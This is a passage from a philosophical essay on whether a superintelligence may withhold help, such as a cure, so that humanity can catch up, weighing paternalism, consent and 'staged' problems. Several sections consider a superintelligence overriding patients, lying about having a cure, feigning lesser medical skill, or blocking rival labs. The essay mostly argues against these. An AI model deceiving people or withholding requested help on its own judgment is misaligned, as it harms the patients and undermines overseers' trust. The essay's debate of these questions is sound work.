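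Understanding why the counterexample works took more effort. The next day, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote on his blog, What's new, that the bare formula looks like "a massive miracle" because more than a thousand terms have to cancel out (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026). Other people had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it to rely on as few miracles as possible.

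Tao's version starts with ordinary multiplication. If you multiply a linear expression by a quadratic one, you get a cubic. You can't always work backwards from the cubic, because (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) could have come from multiplying any one of its factors by the product of the other two. But if you know the linear expression was x − 1 and the cubic then changes very slightly, its factors also change only slightly, so you can still tell which one was x − 1. Multiplication can therefore be reversed locally but not as a whole, which is what the counterexample requires.

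The remaining work is to reduce this to three dimensions and show that the resulting shape is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao confirmed this by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. He also disclosed that he used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and check some of the calculations. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen took a different approach in *Jacobian Conjecture* and could explain which terms appear in the formula, but not their coefficients.

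Experts understood most of the result within about a day, although nobody had found it for decades. They may not always be able to understand a result this quickly. This counterexample fits on three lines, but a superintelligence might produce proofs too long for anyone to read in a lifetime.

Sufficiency often requires only that people can follow an answer. Doctors who understand a cure can make it, teach others to use it and notice when it stops working, even if they could never have discovered it. People would reach parity only if they were also as good as the machine at finding the next cure.

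In Go, chess and mathematics, people learned by seeing the machine's answers. The soldiers without access to the Go program were the ones who didn't improve significantly. If a superintelligence wanted people to catch up in medicine, this would be a reason for it to publish and explain its cures.

### Becoming something that could catch up

Education is the route that changes people least. A student who becomes a doctor is the same person who enrolled. Education could bring people to sufficiency in many fields, but it is unlikely to bring them to parity with a superintelligence. Every person has to start learning from scratch and may need twenty-five years to become an expert, while copying a program also copies everything it has learned.

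People could try to catch up by altering their own minds directly. Cognitive enhancement would use drugs, genetic changes or implants to improve memory and reasoning. Uploading would mean scanning a brain and running the mind on a computer, where it could think much faster. Merging would connect a person's brain so closely to an AI that the two worked as one. In each case, the person who catches up may no longer be the person the helper set out to help.

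Yudkowsky raised a version of this problem with Fred, this time a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Fred would need years of education, answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain before he could say how a well-meaning AI should work. Yudkowsky asked whether today's Fred would recognize any of the people he might become, and left the question open. He also thought that extrapolating a person far enough might produce something too powerful and alien for the original person to understand.

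A person can change greatly and still be the same person. Most adults share hardly any opinions with their four-year-old selves, yet people still say that the child grew up. The child changed gradually, and at each stage she remembered the recent past and kept many of the same attachments. Someone who enhanced her memory a little every few years could have the same kind of continuity. Yudkowsky himself advised humanity to take such changes slowly.

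Uploading is harder to see as growing up. Suppose a scanner copies Ana's brain without harming her, and the copy thinks a thousand times faster than she does. Ana wakes up the next morning as slow as before, so she isn't catching up with the superintelligence, though the copy may be. If the scanner had destroyed her brain, no slower Ana would remain, but it is hard to see why that would turn the copy's success into hers. Some people would reply that anyone with Ana's memories and character is Ana, so she has caught up in at least one body. Even if they are right, the Ana who woke up in her old body still needs as much help as she did the day before.

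The recipient may also be humanity as a whole. If a thousand people enhanced themselves and eight billion did not, most people would still be far behind and would have a thousand more superior helpers.

The superintelligence would probably have to design the enhancements, because nobody else knows how to make them. People might not need its help afterward, just as a patient who has laser eye surgery may never need to see the surgeon again. The same could be true of a genetic change that parents pass on to their children. But if only the superintelligence could repair an implant, or maintain the computers on which uploaded people lived, people would depend on it far more than they did before the enhancements. If it left, uploaded people could die, whereas people who had relied on it only for cures would lose those cures.

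If a woman merged with an AI and fell back to exactly her earlier level of ability when the connection failed, she would have been using something like a very good calculator, and would not have caught up in her own right. If she and the AI were too mixed to separate, there would no longer be a helper and a recipient. The gap would have closed, but not because she had learned to manage without the machine.

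Atkins's suggestion that humanity improve itself would avoid this dependence if people developed the methods themselves. Yudkowsky's breathing space could give them time to try. But someone who hopes enhancement will close the gap has little reason to want the superintelligence to withhold cures in the meantime. Leaving people to struggle with medicine for fifty years would be a very slow way to make them more intelligent, and curable diseases could kill researchers who might otherwise have worked on enhancement.

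### How permanent the gap has to be

Nobody can be sure that humans will never catch up. Superintelligences might reach limits, and people might find a way to enhance themselves that they would recognize as growing up. Even if humans do catch up, the developmental reason for withholding help can fail, because parity may come too late for the people who were denied help. A child who struggles with reading at six can benefit by seven, but a patient who dies for lack of a cure gains nothing when human doctors match the machine a century later.

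The argument requires that humans will not match the helper at the task soon enough to compensate the people who go without help, and that the helper will remain available throughout. It doesn't require humans to be helpless. They may manage well enough alone, as they arguably do now, even if the superintelligence could do the work better. The gap doesn't have to keep widening either, although people would lose more by leaving work to humans if it did. If the helper might disappear, it matters again whether humans can manage alone and whether they get practice.

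People could also decide to do without a helper that was willing to stay. Grown children often move out even though their parents would happily keep cooking for them. Humanity might likewise want to run its own affairs, even if it ran them less well, and practice beforehand would then be useful. But a superintelligence couldn't justify withholding a cure by assuming that people would one day want independence. It would first have to find out whether they wanted it, and whether they were willing to go without the cure to prepare for it.

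## Who consents to help, and who consents to its being withheld

A father may put a winter coat on his four-year-old over her objections, but his wife could rightly be furious if he did the same to her. Donors mostly may not overrule the people they help, and an aid agency that wants to build a clinic abroad usually has to ask the government there first. A superintelligence that withheld a cure from people who wanted it would therefore be acting more like a parent than a donor, and it would need either a parent's justification for overruling them or a different one.

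### Why parents may overrule their children

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) defines paternalism roughly as interfering with someone's liberty purely for that person's own good. Dworkin thinks parents may do this, and sometimes must, because children lack some of the abilities that rational decisions require. Small children find it very hard to put off a pleasure, for example, and a mistake can injure them for life. As a limit on this power, he describes a parent's interference as a "wager" that the child will eventually see that it was right, and calls that later approval future-oriented consent. A girl who hates school at seven may be glad at twenty-five that her parents made her go.

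Schapiro (1999) writes in *What is a child?* that to treat someone like a child is to act as if her life is "not quite her own to lead". In her later article *Childhood and Personhood*, she asks what could justify this. She thinks the common answer, that children choose badly, can't be the basic reason, because plenty of adults do too, and being better at choosing doesn't entitle anyone to impose help on them. For example, a sighted person may offer a blind man a guide dog but may not make him take it.

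Schapiro argues that children can't yet make choices that are fully theirs, whether good or bad. They have strong impulses but haven't finished forming a point of view from which to accept or reject them. She compares a child, who is not herself yet, with a severely depressed friend who tries to quit a job she loves and may not be herself any more. Adults who take charge in the meantime must protect the child's interests and also help her become able to govern herself. Kind parents who kept their daughter childish would fail to meet the second requirement.

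Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, doubts that being in search of oneself, as Schapiro describes teenagers, separates children from adults. The same is true of many people in their twenties and some "forty-something tech executives", and nobody may run their lives for them. Schroeder thinks parents may do this for their children because of the relationship between them. Parents are committed to their children for many years and influence them so much that they help create the person who will later look back. When Schroeder's seven-year-old asked him to write a book with her, he kept her at it by insisting and by letting her stay up late. She would probably have forgotten the idea otherwise, but it became her own ambition, and soon she was the one insisting. Schroeder admits that such parents are making a bet, which may have worked out for Tiger Woods's father but failed for a thousand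 other golfing fathers.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that children have a "right to an open future". Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, explains that Feinberg thought adults hold some rights in trust for children who can't use them yet. A two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs would be violating, in advance, her right to do so.

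Millum replies that this example persuades people partly because cutting off a baby's legs injures her now, whatever she might have done later. He also denies that a person's right to decide something in the future stops others from deciding it today. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, it doesn't matter that he would refuse tomorrow. And unless children have a right to every possible option, which Millum finds implausible, another argument is needed to show which options adults must keep open. He concludes in *No right to an open future* that whatever is sound in such claims rests on children's interests or on less controversial rights. Appealing to an open future doesn't settle whether to publish the cure either, because publishing it would close off the chance to discover it first, and withholding it would close off every option of the patients who died.

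### Why donors need an agreement

Donors deal with adults, so they rely on agreement. A government can refuse aid, as India refused most foreign governments' offers of relief after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. In the 2005 Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness, donor and recipient governments made this a principle, which they called "ownership". Recipient governments would lead their own development policies, and donors would respect their leadership and help them get better at it.

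Ownership was hard to measure. The signatories counted the countries that had a workable national development strategy, and the World Bank graded the strategies, so a government could get a poor mark for ownership from one of its own lenders. Agreement also means less when a finance minister can't pay the country's teachers without the loan. Many of the governments that accepted the long lists of conditions Ellerman complained about were in roughly this position.

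Even a government that is free to refuse help may not speak for the people who need it. After Cyclone Nargis killed well over 100,000 people in Myanmar in 2008, the military government kept most foreign aid workers out for about three weeks, though the villagers in the flooded delta had not refused help. Later that year in Accra, donors and recipients promised to involve parliaments and civil society more, but that helps only where a government tolerates them. A superintelligence looking for someone to accept or decline a cure on humanity's behalf would face the same problem, because any government that declined would be deciding for the patients in its country.

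### What a permanent gap removes

A grown woman can judge whether her parents were right to send her to school because she now knows roughly what they knew. She can read, she has had jobs, and she may have children of her own. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that consent given after the event can justify an action just as permission given beforehand can. He means that the person doesn't mind and gives up any claim to compensation, which is different from being glad. (You might be glad that a prankster threw your bag into a river, because a scorpion had crawled into it, and still want him to pay for the bag.)

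If people could never understand why a superintelligence had withheld a cure, they couldn't look back on the decision as this woman does, and could only take the helper's word that it was right.

However, people may not need to understand medicine as well as the machine does. A woman might be able to judge whether twenty years of human research had been worth the deaths. But if she can judge that afterwards, she can probably judge it beforehand, and the superintelligence could ask her. Future-oriented consent is needed only for people who can't judge a policy now but will be able to later, such as seven-year-olds who are sent to school. Adults could be in this position too, if their judgement improved while their medical skill stayed far behind. Yudkowsky hopes for this kind of improvement, with people growing wise enough for direct voting.

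Patients who died because a cure was withheld could not approve of that decision later. Chwang considers a similar problem, in which lightning kills someone before he can approve of what another person did for him. One of his replies is that the helper may have acted rightly if it was reasonable to expect approval. This seems correct about a father who sent his son to a school the boy hated, even if the boy died two years later, at nine. But a superintelligence that lets a woman die of a curable disease against her wishes can't reasonably expect her to approve later. It could only get approval from other people, such as her grandchildren.

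The grandchildren's approval might also be too easy to get. Parents instil many of the values by which their children later judge them, and cults do the same with their members. Chwang answers that approval counts only if people reach it through their own reasoning, though he leaves open exactly where legitimate influence ends. A superintelligence could probably talk people into approving of almost anything. On Schroeder's account, its influence might even count in its favour, because it could be more committed to people than any parent and do more to shape who they become. But the more a helper shapes the people who judge it, the less their approval shows that it was right. A parent's influence usually weakens as a child meets teachers, friends and people who disagree with her parents, but a permanently superior helper's might never weaken.

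Schapiro's account doesn't excuse the helper either. A professor of medicine may look as ignorant as a toddler next to a superintelligence, but unlike a toddler, she has formed her own view of how she wants to live. She lacks skill, but Schapiro denies that this gives anyone authority over an adult. Schapiro notes that doctors owe adult patients the truth, however little medicine the patients know.

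### Asking people now

A superintelligence could ask for consent instead of needing an excuse for proceeding without it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), a proposal for AI that helps people flourish, contrasts "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help them act on their longer-term goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces the goals. One person might choose a system that just follows instructions, while another might choose one that makes her work things out for herself.

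People can agree to have an answer kept from them without knowing what it is. Patients in blinded drug trials do something similar when doctors explain the risks and they agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. A superintelligence could tell people that it had a cure, how many of them would die each year without it, and how long human researchers would probably take to find one. People could then decide whether to have the cure withheld, even if they didn't understand the chemistry.

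Some people might ask a superintelligence to wait before giving them a cure, and it could then withhold the cure from them without overruling them. Most patients would presumably want the cure. A superintelligence that wants to hold back could therefore get actual consent from some people, but they are unlikely to be the ones who most need help.

### Deciding in advance

People might find it easier to agree to a rule before they know whom it will hurt. Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when the Sirens' song made him beg for release. Gerald Dworkin thinks the crew may ignore Odysseus's pleas because he asked them to. Dworkin also thinks people who know they are sometimes irrational could sensibly agree to what he calls "social insurance policies", such as a compulsory waiting period before an irreversible decision.

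A country might in this way ask a superintelligence to leave medicine to human researchers for twenty years, whatever anyone said later. Dworkin would have doubts, because people who accept such a policy are almost signing a blank cheque. He wants strict limits: the authorities must prove that the harm is real and likely, and if they can prevent it without restricting liberty, they must do so, even at great expense. If the country fears that doctors will lose their skills, the superintelligence could publish the cure and the country could pay for more training. Dworkin is also readiest to accept restrictions that protect a person's ability to make choices later, and dying of a curable disease ends that ability.

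*Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (Sun 2025) objects to holding people to such promises, at least where their bodies are concerned. Its main example comes from a video that went viral in 2013. A woman called Jessica was about to swing into a canyon on a rope and had told her boyfriend, Clayton, to push her if she couldn't jump. At the edge she repeatedly begged him not to. He pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad.

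Sun still thinks Clayton wronged Jessica. When Jessica gave her permission, she couldn't know how she would feel at the edge. Fear is a good reason to reconsider, and it doesn't show that she had lost her mind. Sun also argues that people have no authority to take away their future selves' power to protect their own bodies. She limits this argument to what others may do to someone's body, and accepts that a person can give away property for good.

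Sun's argument about bodies doesn't strictly apply to a helper that keeps quiet about a cure, since it doesn't touch anyone, but her point about information does. A healthy man who votes for the twenty-year rule at thirty may know the death rates, but he doesn't know what it will be like to have the disease at forty-five. If he then asks for the cure, he has learned something, not lost his judgment as Ulysses did when he heard the Sirens. His daughter, born a year after the vote, never agreed to the rule.

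### Guessing what people would say

When people refuse to agree, a helper can still appeal to hypothetical consent, which is what they would agree to if they knew more or thought more clearly. Extrapolated volition relies on hypothetical consent, which has a poor reputation in philosophy. Chwang defends consent after the event partly because people would then not have to rely on hypothetical consent.

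The classic objection to relying on hypothetical consent comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wrote in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because you didn't know its value. If you learn on Tuesday that it is valuable, nobody can make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed to on Monday.

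Ronald Dworkin allowed that imagining an agreement can draw attention to reasons for thinking an arrangement fair. But then those reasons justify the arrangement, and the imagined agreement adds nothing. If wiser versions of today's patients would want to leave the cure undiscovered because the search is valuable, the value of the search has to justify the deaths. A superintelligence can't strengthen that justification by telling patients they would have agreed.

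The philosopher David Enoch defended hypothetical consent in a 2017 article, *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*. He distinguishes two things people want from autonomy, which are sovereignty, or having the final say over one's own life, and non-alienation, or having a life that fits one's deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can't give anyone the final say, but it can matter to whether an action fits the deepest commitments of the person it affects.

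For example, suppose two unconscious patients need blood and neither has left instructions. One is a devout Jehovah's Witness who would certainly refuse a transfusion, and the other would accept one. Enoch's distinction explains why a surgeon has a reason to treat them differently, even though a transfusion would save both. It gives much less support for overruling a patient who is awake and asking for a cure, because she can exercise her sovereignty by speaking.

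Yudkowsky's scheme grades extrapolated wishes by their distance from the person. A wish is at short distance if she would readily agree with it once someone explained it, at medium distance if she would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at long distance if she would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky warned people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point of ready agreement, which limits them to short distances. "You would want me to let you die so that human researchers can find the cure" will rarely describe a short-distance wish.

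He was less strict with machines, allowing them to heed even a long-distance wish if it was a warning. If people's distant future selves valued cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow, that might be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill their lives with cheesecake. His scheme could therefore give some weight to a distant warning against accepting the cure.

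Human friends often guess badly, but Sun describes a surgeon who is good at predicting what people will like. A patient with a broken nose agrees to a repair and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon improves the nose anyway, and the patient wakes up and loves it. Sun thinks the surgeon seriously wronged the patient. If she is right, a superintelligence that could perfectly predict people's considered wishes would still need a further reason to act on them against a patient's refusal. It would also need a further reason to overrule a patient's request, provided that withholding something from a patient requires consent at all.

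### Help that people can't conceive of

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers help that, unlike a cure, its recipients couldn't imagine. He supposes that ants have somehow aligned humans with themselves, so that humans do what the ants want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. He writes short memoirs by humans who live under different versions of this arrangement.

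In one memoir, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognize. When a deadly fungus appears, they can steer infected ants away from the colony, but they can't develop an antifungal because it is far beyond what an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse. In another memoir, the humans do whatever they think the ants would want if the ants understood what humans understand. After debate, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster, and humans start building ant spaceships.

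Asking the ants would not have helped in either case. If they had to understand the help before receiving it, they would be left to the fungus, and guessing what they would want leads to spaceships that no ant asked for. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could grasp relativity would have to be very different from real ants. The Council might give up on the question and maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

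*Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes paternalists who judge someone's values by the standard of that person's own "true" or "ideal" self from those who use a standard wholly outside that person's point of view. The Council sets out to use the ants' own standard but may end up using a human one. A superintelligence that extrapolated people's values far enough could do the same without anyone noticing, because nobody could check its work.

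The problem is less serious for a cure. Most people who take antibiotics couldn't explain how they work, but they know what it means to get better, and they can agree to that. Consent fails when people can't grasp the result, as with the spaceships, or the reason for withholding help. If a superintelligence withheld the cure for a reason no human could ever understand, people might still decide to trust it, but they couldn't agree with the reason.

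### Whether keeping quiet needs consent

One could reply that a helper needs nobody's permission to do nothing. A stranger who doesn't give you a thousand pounds hasn't overruled you. Keeping quiet about a cure isn't paternalism on Gerald Dworkin's definition, because it doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty. Schroeder defines paternalism more broadly, as any attempt to influence someone's options out of a concern that she would otherwise choose poorly. A helper that withholds a cure in case people become lazy fits that definition well.

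Whether withholding a cure counts as interference depends largely on how the helper keeps it secret. If a patient asks whether a cure exists and the superintelligence lies, it takes a decision away from her, since Schapiro counts deception, along with force and coercion, as a way of doing that. If it stops a rival laboratory from building another machine that would publish the cure, it is interfering in the ordinary sense. It could refuse to answer instead, but millions of people would ask, and they would learn a good deal from a refusal.

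Consent to an omission can also matter because it releases someone from an obligation. If you have promised to drive your neighbour to hospital, she can release you from the promise, but her brother can't. Many people think that a bystander who can save a life with little risk or effort has a duty to do it. If a superintelligence has such a duty to a patient, only the patient can release it from that duty.

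### The patient and the researcher

Suppose Ruth has motor neurone disease and will probably die within three years. Daniel has studied the disease for fifteen years, thinks he is getting close, and badly wants to be the one who solves it. The superintelligence has a cure. Ruth asks for it now, and Daniel asks the machine to wait.

Daniel and Ruth are both competent adults who understand what they are asking for, so the machine can't treat either as a child. It could put the question to a vote. In a region of a million people where about 50 have the disease, 600,000 might vote with Daniel and 400,000 with Ruth. The patients would then make up at most one in 8,000 of the losing side. The majority would give up very little, while the patients may die. As with aid ownership, most of the people who agreed did not need the help themselves.

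A vote would be fairer if nobody yet knew who would fall ill. The lifetime risk of motor neurone disease is roughly one in 300, and some people might accept that risk to live in a society that still made its own discoveries. But they would also be accepting it for those who voted no. Ruth could still say that she understands the bargain better now than when she was healthy. Voting makes more sense for matters people have to settle together, such as whether to keep paying for Daniel's laboratory.

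The machine could instead give the cure only to people who opt in. Ruth would get it, and Daniel could ask not to see the formula. This seems to give each of them control over their own life, but only for a short time. Ruth's doctor would notice her recovery, other patients would ask how it happened, and a chemist could analyse the drug. Nobody could reasonably ask Ruth to keep the secret while people in the next ward died. Within weeks Daniel would know that a cure existed, and he would have to keep away from most of his colleagues to avoid learning what it was.

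To protect Daniel, the superintelligence could treat patients itself and never reveal the formula. But he would still know that the problem had a solution, and human doctors couldn't make the drug if the superintelligence stopped supplying it. Patients would then depend on the superintelligence more than if it had published the formula, even though the policy was meant to preserve human independence.

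People like Daniel might prefer to live and work together in a zone without superintelligent help, much as Amish communities limit the technology they use. But ideas are harder to keep out than machines, and one visitor with a phone could tell everyone the formula. The zone could search visitors and censor messages, but then it would be controlling people who might object.

A patient in the zone would need to be free to leave. Otherwise, her decision to move there would be the kind of irrevocable commitment that Sun's point about information counts against. Children would be a harder case, because a six-year-old boy with a curable disease has not chosen to live without the cure. His parents can't defend their choice as a bet that he will later approve if he will probably die before he is old enough to do so. If the disease were infectious, the zone would also put its neighbours at risk.

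Of these arrangements, opting in comes closest to giving both Ruth and Daniel what they can fairly ask for, though it protects Ruth much better. She needs the superintelligence to give her the cure, while he needs it to withhold the cure from everyone. Daniel would lose something real if the cure came out, perhaps the main purpose of his working life, but his wish to find it himself doesn't reduce what the superintelligence owes Ruth. If all 50 patients knew the facts and asked the superintelligence to give Daniel another year, it could wait. It would have to stop withholding the cure from any patient who changed her mind, and ask again whenever a doctor diagnosed someone new.

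## When withheld help turns a problem into an exercise

Suppose the superintelligence does what Daniel asks and keeps quiet. Ruth dies, and so do most of the other patients who were ill when he asked. Daniel finds the cure himself after eight more years in the laboratory. He wanted to be the one who solved the disease, but the machine had the answer all along, so it isn't obvious that he got what he wanted.

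Daniel was working on a staged problem. A problem is staged if a helper can solve it with trivial effort and resources, the helper knows this, and the helper's choice is the only reason the problem remains. If finding a cure would take every computer on Earth ten years, a superintelligence that declined to look for it would be rationing resources, not staging the problem. A landlord who hasn't heard about a dripping tap isn't staging the drip. If a government has banned the only drug that works, patients stay ill because of the ban, whatever the helper does. The helper doesn't need to have the answer already. A superintelligence that had never thought about motor neurone disease, but knew it could find a cure in a second, would be staging the problem if it didn't look.

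Teachers often withhold answers. A teacher who asks a class to multiply 17 by 24 doesn't tell them it's 408, because the children will need to multiply later on and nobody needs that particular answer. When the machine withholds an answer from Daniel, his work on motor neurone disease resembles an exercise because someone could simply tell him the answer. But the disease doesn't exist for his education, and the patients are really ill.

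Games also contain difficulties that someone could easily remove. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue, Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball 400 yards to the hole, but she accepts rules that require her to hit it with a club, because without them there would be no golf. A staged problem also contains an unnecessary obstacle, but the people who face it may not have accepted it, and may not even know it is unnecessary.

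Most hard problems in history were real, not games or staged challenges. Doctors in 1850 couldn't cure tuberculosis, and nobody was withholding a cure from them, so people who wanted one had to find it.

### An objection to protecting human discovery

One defence of the machine's silence is that solving problems is a large part of what makes human life worthwhile, and a machine that published every answer would take it away. The idea of a staged problem suggests an objection to this defence:

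1. The worth of solving a problem depends partly on the problem's needing to be solved by us.
2. A staged problem doesn't need to be solved by us.
3. So a helper who withholds answers to protect the worth of human problem-solving destroys part of what it meant to protect.

This objection applies to a helper that has given up on handover and withholds answers because it thinks human discovery is valuable in itself. It would apply even if the problem hurt nobody. It doesn't apply to the developmental reason for withholding help, since a teacher doesn't mind that nobody needs the 408.

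Daniel could reply that his work was needed. Once the machine had decided to say nothing, patients would keep dying until some human found the cure, and he found it.

If a volunteer firefighter carries a child out of a burning house and later learns that a friend started the fire to let him be a hero, he still saved the child, and he was as brave as he thought. But the friend can't use the rescue to justify the fire, because without the fire the child would have been safe. A superintelligence that leaves a disease for people to cure didn't cause the disease. It is less like the arsonist than like someone who could have turned on the sprinklers but left them off so that the volunteer could go in.

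Suppose the disease kills 1,000 people a year. If the machine publishes the cure today, it saves 1,000 people every year. If it waits eight years for Daniel to find the cure, 8,000 people die first, and then he saves the same 1,000 a year that the machine would have saved. His usefulness is real, but the machine could give it to him only by leaving those 8,000 people without help. If he wants to be useful because he cares about patients, he shouldn't want the machine to wait. A staged problem requires human solvers only as long as the helper withholds the solution, which is enough to support the objection.

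### What a solution is worth when nobody needed it

The more doubtful premise is that the worth of solving a problem depends on need. Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) gives a reason to reject it. For Bradford, an achievement is a difficult process by which a person competently brings about some product, and a process is difficult if it takes enough effort. The product may be worth nothing in itself, as when someone climbs to the top of a mountain and comes straight down. Bradford thinks achievements are valuable largely because people exercise their will and reason in overcoming difficulty, though a valuable product can add to an achievement's value.

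On this account, nobody has to need the result. Daniel's eight years took as much effort and skill as they would have if no machine had existed.

A well-known story about the mathematician George Dantzig supports Bradford. As a student at Berkeley in 1939, Dantzig came late to a statistics class and copied two problems from the blackboard, assuming they were homework. Some days later he handed in his solutions and apologized for taking so long, not knowing that the problems had been unsolved. Dantzig mistook new problems for an exercise, and Daniel made the opposite mistake. It would be odd to say that Dantzig's proofs were worth less while he believed they were homework, or that Daniel's skill becomes worthless when he learns about the machine.

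However, if discovery is valuable because it is difficult, the machine has less reason to withhold a cure. Publishing one leaves people plenty of other difficult things to do, including many that can be put off without hurting anyone. Bradford's account therefore weakens the case for staging problems as well as the objection to it.

Difficulty can't be all that people care about, either. Some nineteenth-century British prisons made inmates climb a treadwheel for hours every day. Some wheels ground corn or pumped water, and others powered nothing. Bradford could correctly reply that walking on a wheel takes little reasoning, but a prisoner made to solve chess problems all day to no purpose might resent that too.

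In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a world in which technology can do everything better than people can. Jobs would go first, but even exercise and raising children could lose their practical point if a pill could keep people fit and a machine could raise a happier child. People could still adopt what Bostrom calls artificial purposes, as the golfer does, to have something to strive for. He thinks such purposes could fill much of a life, but that leaves open whether they are as good as purposes that arise without anyone arranging them.

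Some tasks would need particular people even then. Bostrom describes how one person can give another a purpose by wanting them to do something through their own efforts. If a father wants his daughter to write the speech for his seventieth birthday, a better speech from a machine is no use to him. Nobody else can make your apology for you. A helper couldn't turn these problems into exercises by withholding help, because it could never have solved them. Ruth's cure is different because she doesn't mind who finds it.

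Yudkowsky is more sympathetic to the idea that need matters. In his Fun Theory essays, posted in 2008 and 2009, he argued that making a life easier doesn't always improve it, just as making a video game easier doesn't always improve the game. He wanted to clear away dull work to make room for better challenges. He also thought people can reasonably value at once the result of an effort, the experience of making that effort, and the process itself. A problem that matters only because it is hard would lack a result worth valuing.

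In another of the essays, *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky complained about Aslan, the godlike lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who does the important work himself and leaves the human children as hangers-on. If Aslan stayed out of the next battle, the children would have to win it themselves, but they would still be living in a story where he could easily have ended the war. Yudkowsky would rather have no Aslan than one who sits out some of the battles. He preferred a world that runs on better rules, which people can learn and use for their own plans, to one with a deity they can pray to.

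A staged problem can still be difficult and take skill to solve. Solving it can help people, but only because the helper left them waiting for help. Daniel also wanted to be the first to find the answer, but if a machine already has it, withholding it can only let him be the first human to do so.

### Two ways up a mountain

Ines walks up a mountain every Sunday, though she could take the cable car. Tom, who has never liked walking, wants to get to the restaurant at the top for his sister's wedding lunch. The cable car's operator thinks Tom should exercise more, so he switches it off and puts up a sign saying it has broken down. Tom climbs for four hours and arrives exhausted and rather proud, but he has missed the meal and is only in time for coffee.

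On Bradford's account, Tom's climb may be the greater achievement because he found it harder. He also believed he had no other way up, while Ines knew she could have ridden. If effort were worthwhile because it seemed necessary, Tom would have had the better day.

Tom will be furious when he learns about the switch, because the operator chose the obstacle for him and lied about it. The fact that the climb was unnecessary doesn't explain his anger, since Ines's climb was unnecessary too and she will be back next Sunday. The objection to staged problems therefore puts too much weight on need. People can find great value in overcoming obstacles they don't need to face, provided they chose them.

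The operator imposed a walk on Tom and deceived him about the cable car, and he could have done either without the other. He could have put up a notice saying that the cable car worked but that he had turned it off because walking is good for people. Tom would still have missed lunch, but he could have complained, telephoned the owner or asked his sister to move the party. It is also possible to deceive people without imposing anything on them. Guests at a murder-mystery dinner agree to let the host mislead them, and they don't feel cheated when they learn the truth.

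Withholding a cure from patients who want it imposes an obstacle on them whether or not the helper admits to it. If the helper does admit to it, people can at least argue, but this does little for researchers who want to feel needed, since they know that the machine could finish their work in a second. It also changes the problem they are working on, because knowing that a cure exists is a hint. A chess player who reads "White to play and win" under a diagram gets the same kind of hint, and will look at moves she would never have considered during a real game.

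If a superintelligence hides the fact that it has the answer, people can still feel that their work is necessary, but everyone is being deceived. The deception would have to be large, because people who know that a superintelligence exists will suspect it of having the answer. To hide a cure, for example, it would have to pretend to be worse at medicine than it is. And if people discovered that it had staged even one problem, every researcher who had made a discovery since it was built could wonder whether it had left the problem for them.

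Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, Suits describes a utopia in which computers hold all scientific knowledge and can supply houses on demand. Some inhabitants miss building and investigating, and take them up again as games. In time they can't bear to think of their work as only a game, so they convince themselves that houses built by people are better and that the old scientific problems need solving again. They then persuade others that the computers are enemies of humanity, and finally ban the computers. Eventually everyone believes the work is vital, though no outsider has deceived them.

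Ines might have a reason to want the cable car switched off. In *Harmful Options*, another of the Fun Theory essays, Yudkowsky pointed out that an extra option can make people worse off, even if they are free to refuse it. On a wet Sunday, with the cabins passing overhead, Ines has to keep deciding to walk. She could instead ask the operator not to sell her tickets, so that Tom could still ride.

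Daniel can't make an arrangement like Ines's. A cable car doesn't stop her from climbing the mountain whenever she likes, but a published cure ends his search for good, and he would struggle not to hear about it. The comparison with climbing understates what he stands to lose. But the machine could have let him be first only by not looking for the cure, because once it had found one, keeping quiet could only make him think he was first.

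### The dispute over AI proofs

Mathematicians faced a version of this problem in 2026. Mathematics is a useful test because nobody falls ill while a conjecture stays open, so the dispute shows more clearly how much people value an answer they didn't find themselves.

On September 8, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a statement describing a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematics. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that the medallists argued that mathematics aims at human understanding as well as solutions, and that the "mass production" of AI proofs endangers the culture that produces that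 understanding. They also saw their field as a test case for other professions. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by September 22, according to Hairer's *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026).

Terence Tao, who had explained the Jacobian counterexample in July, signed it too. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted Tao's warning that people are now using up good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" and could make them scarce. Tao added that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to "flatten it" before the original project reaches its full potential. Mathematicians might respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves.

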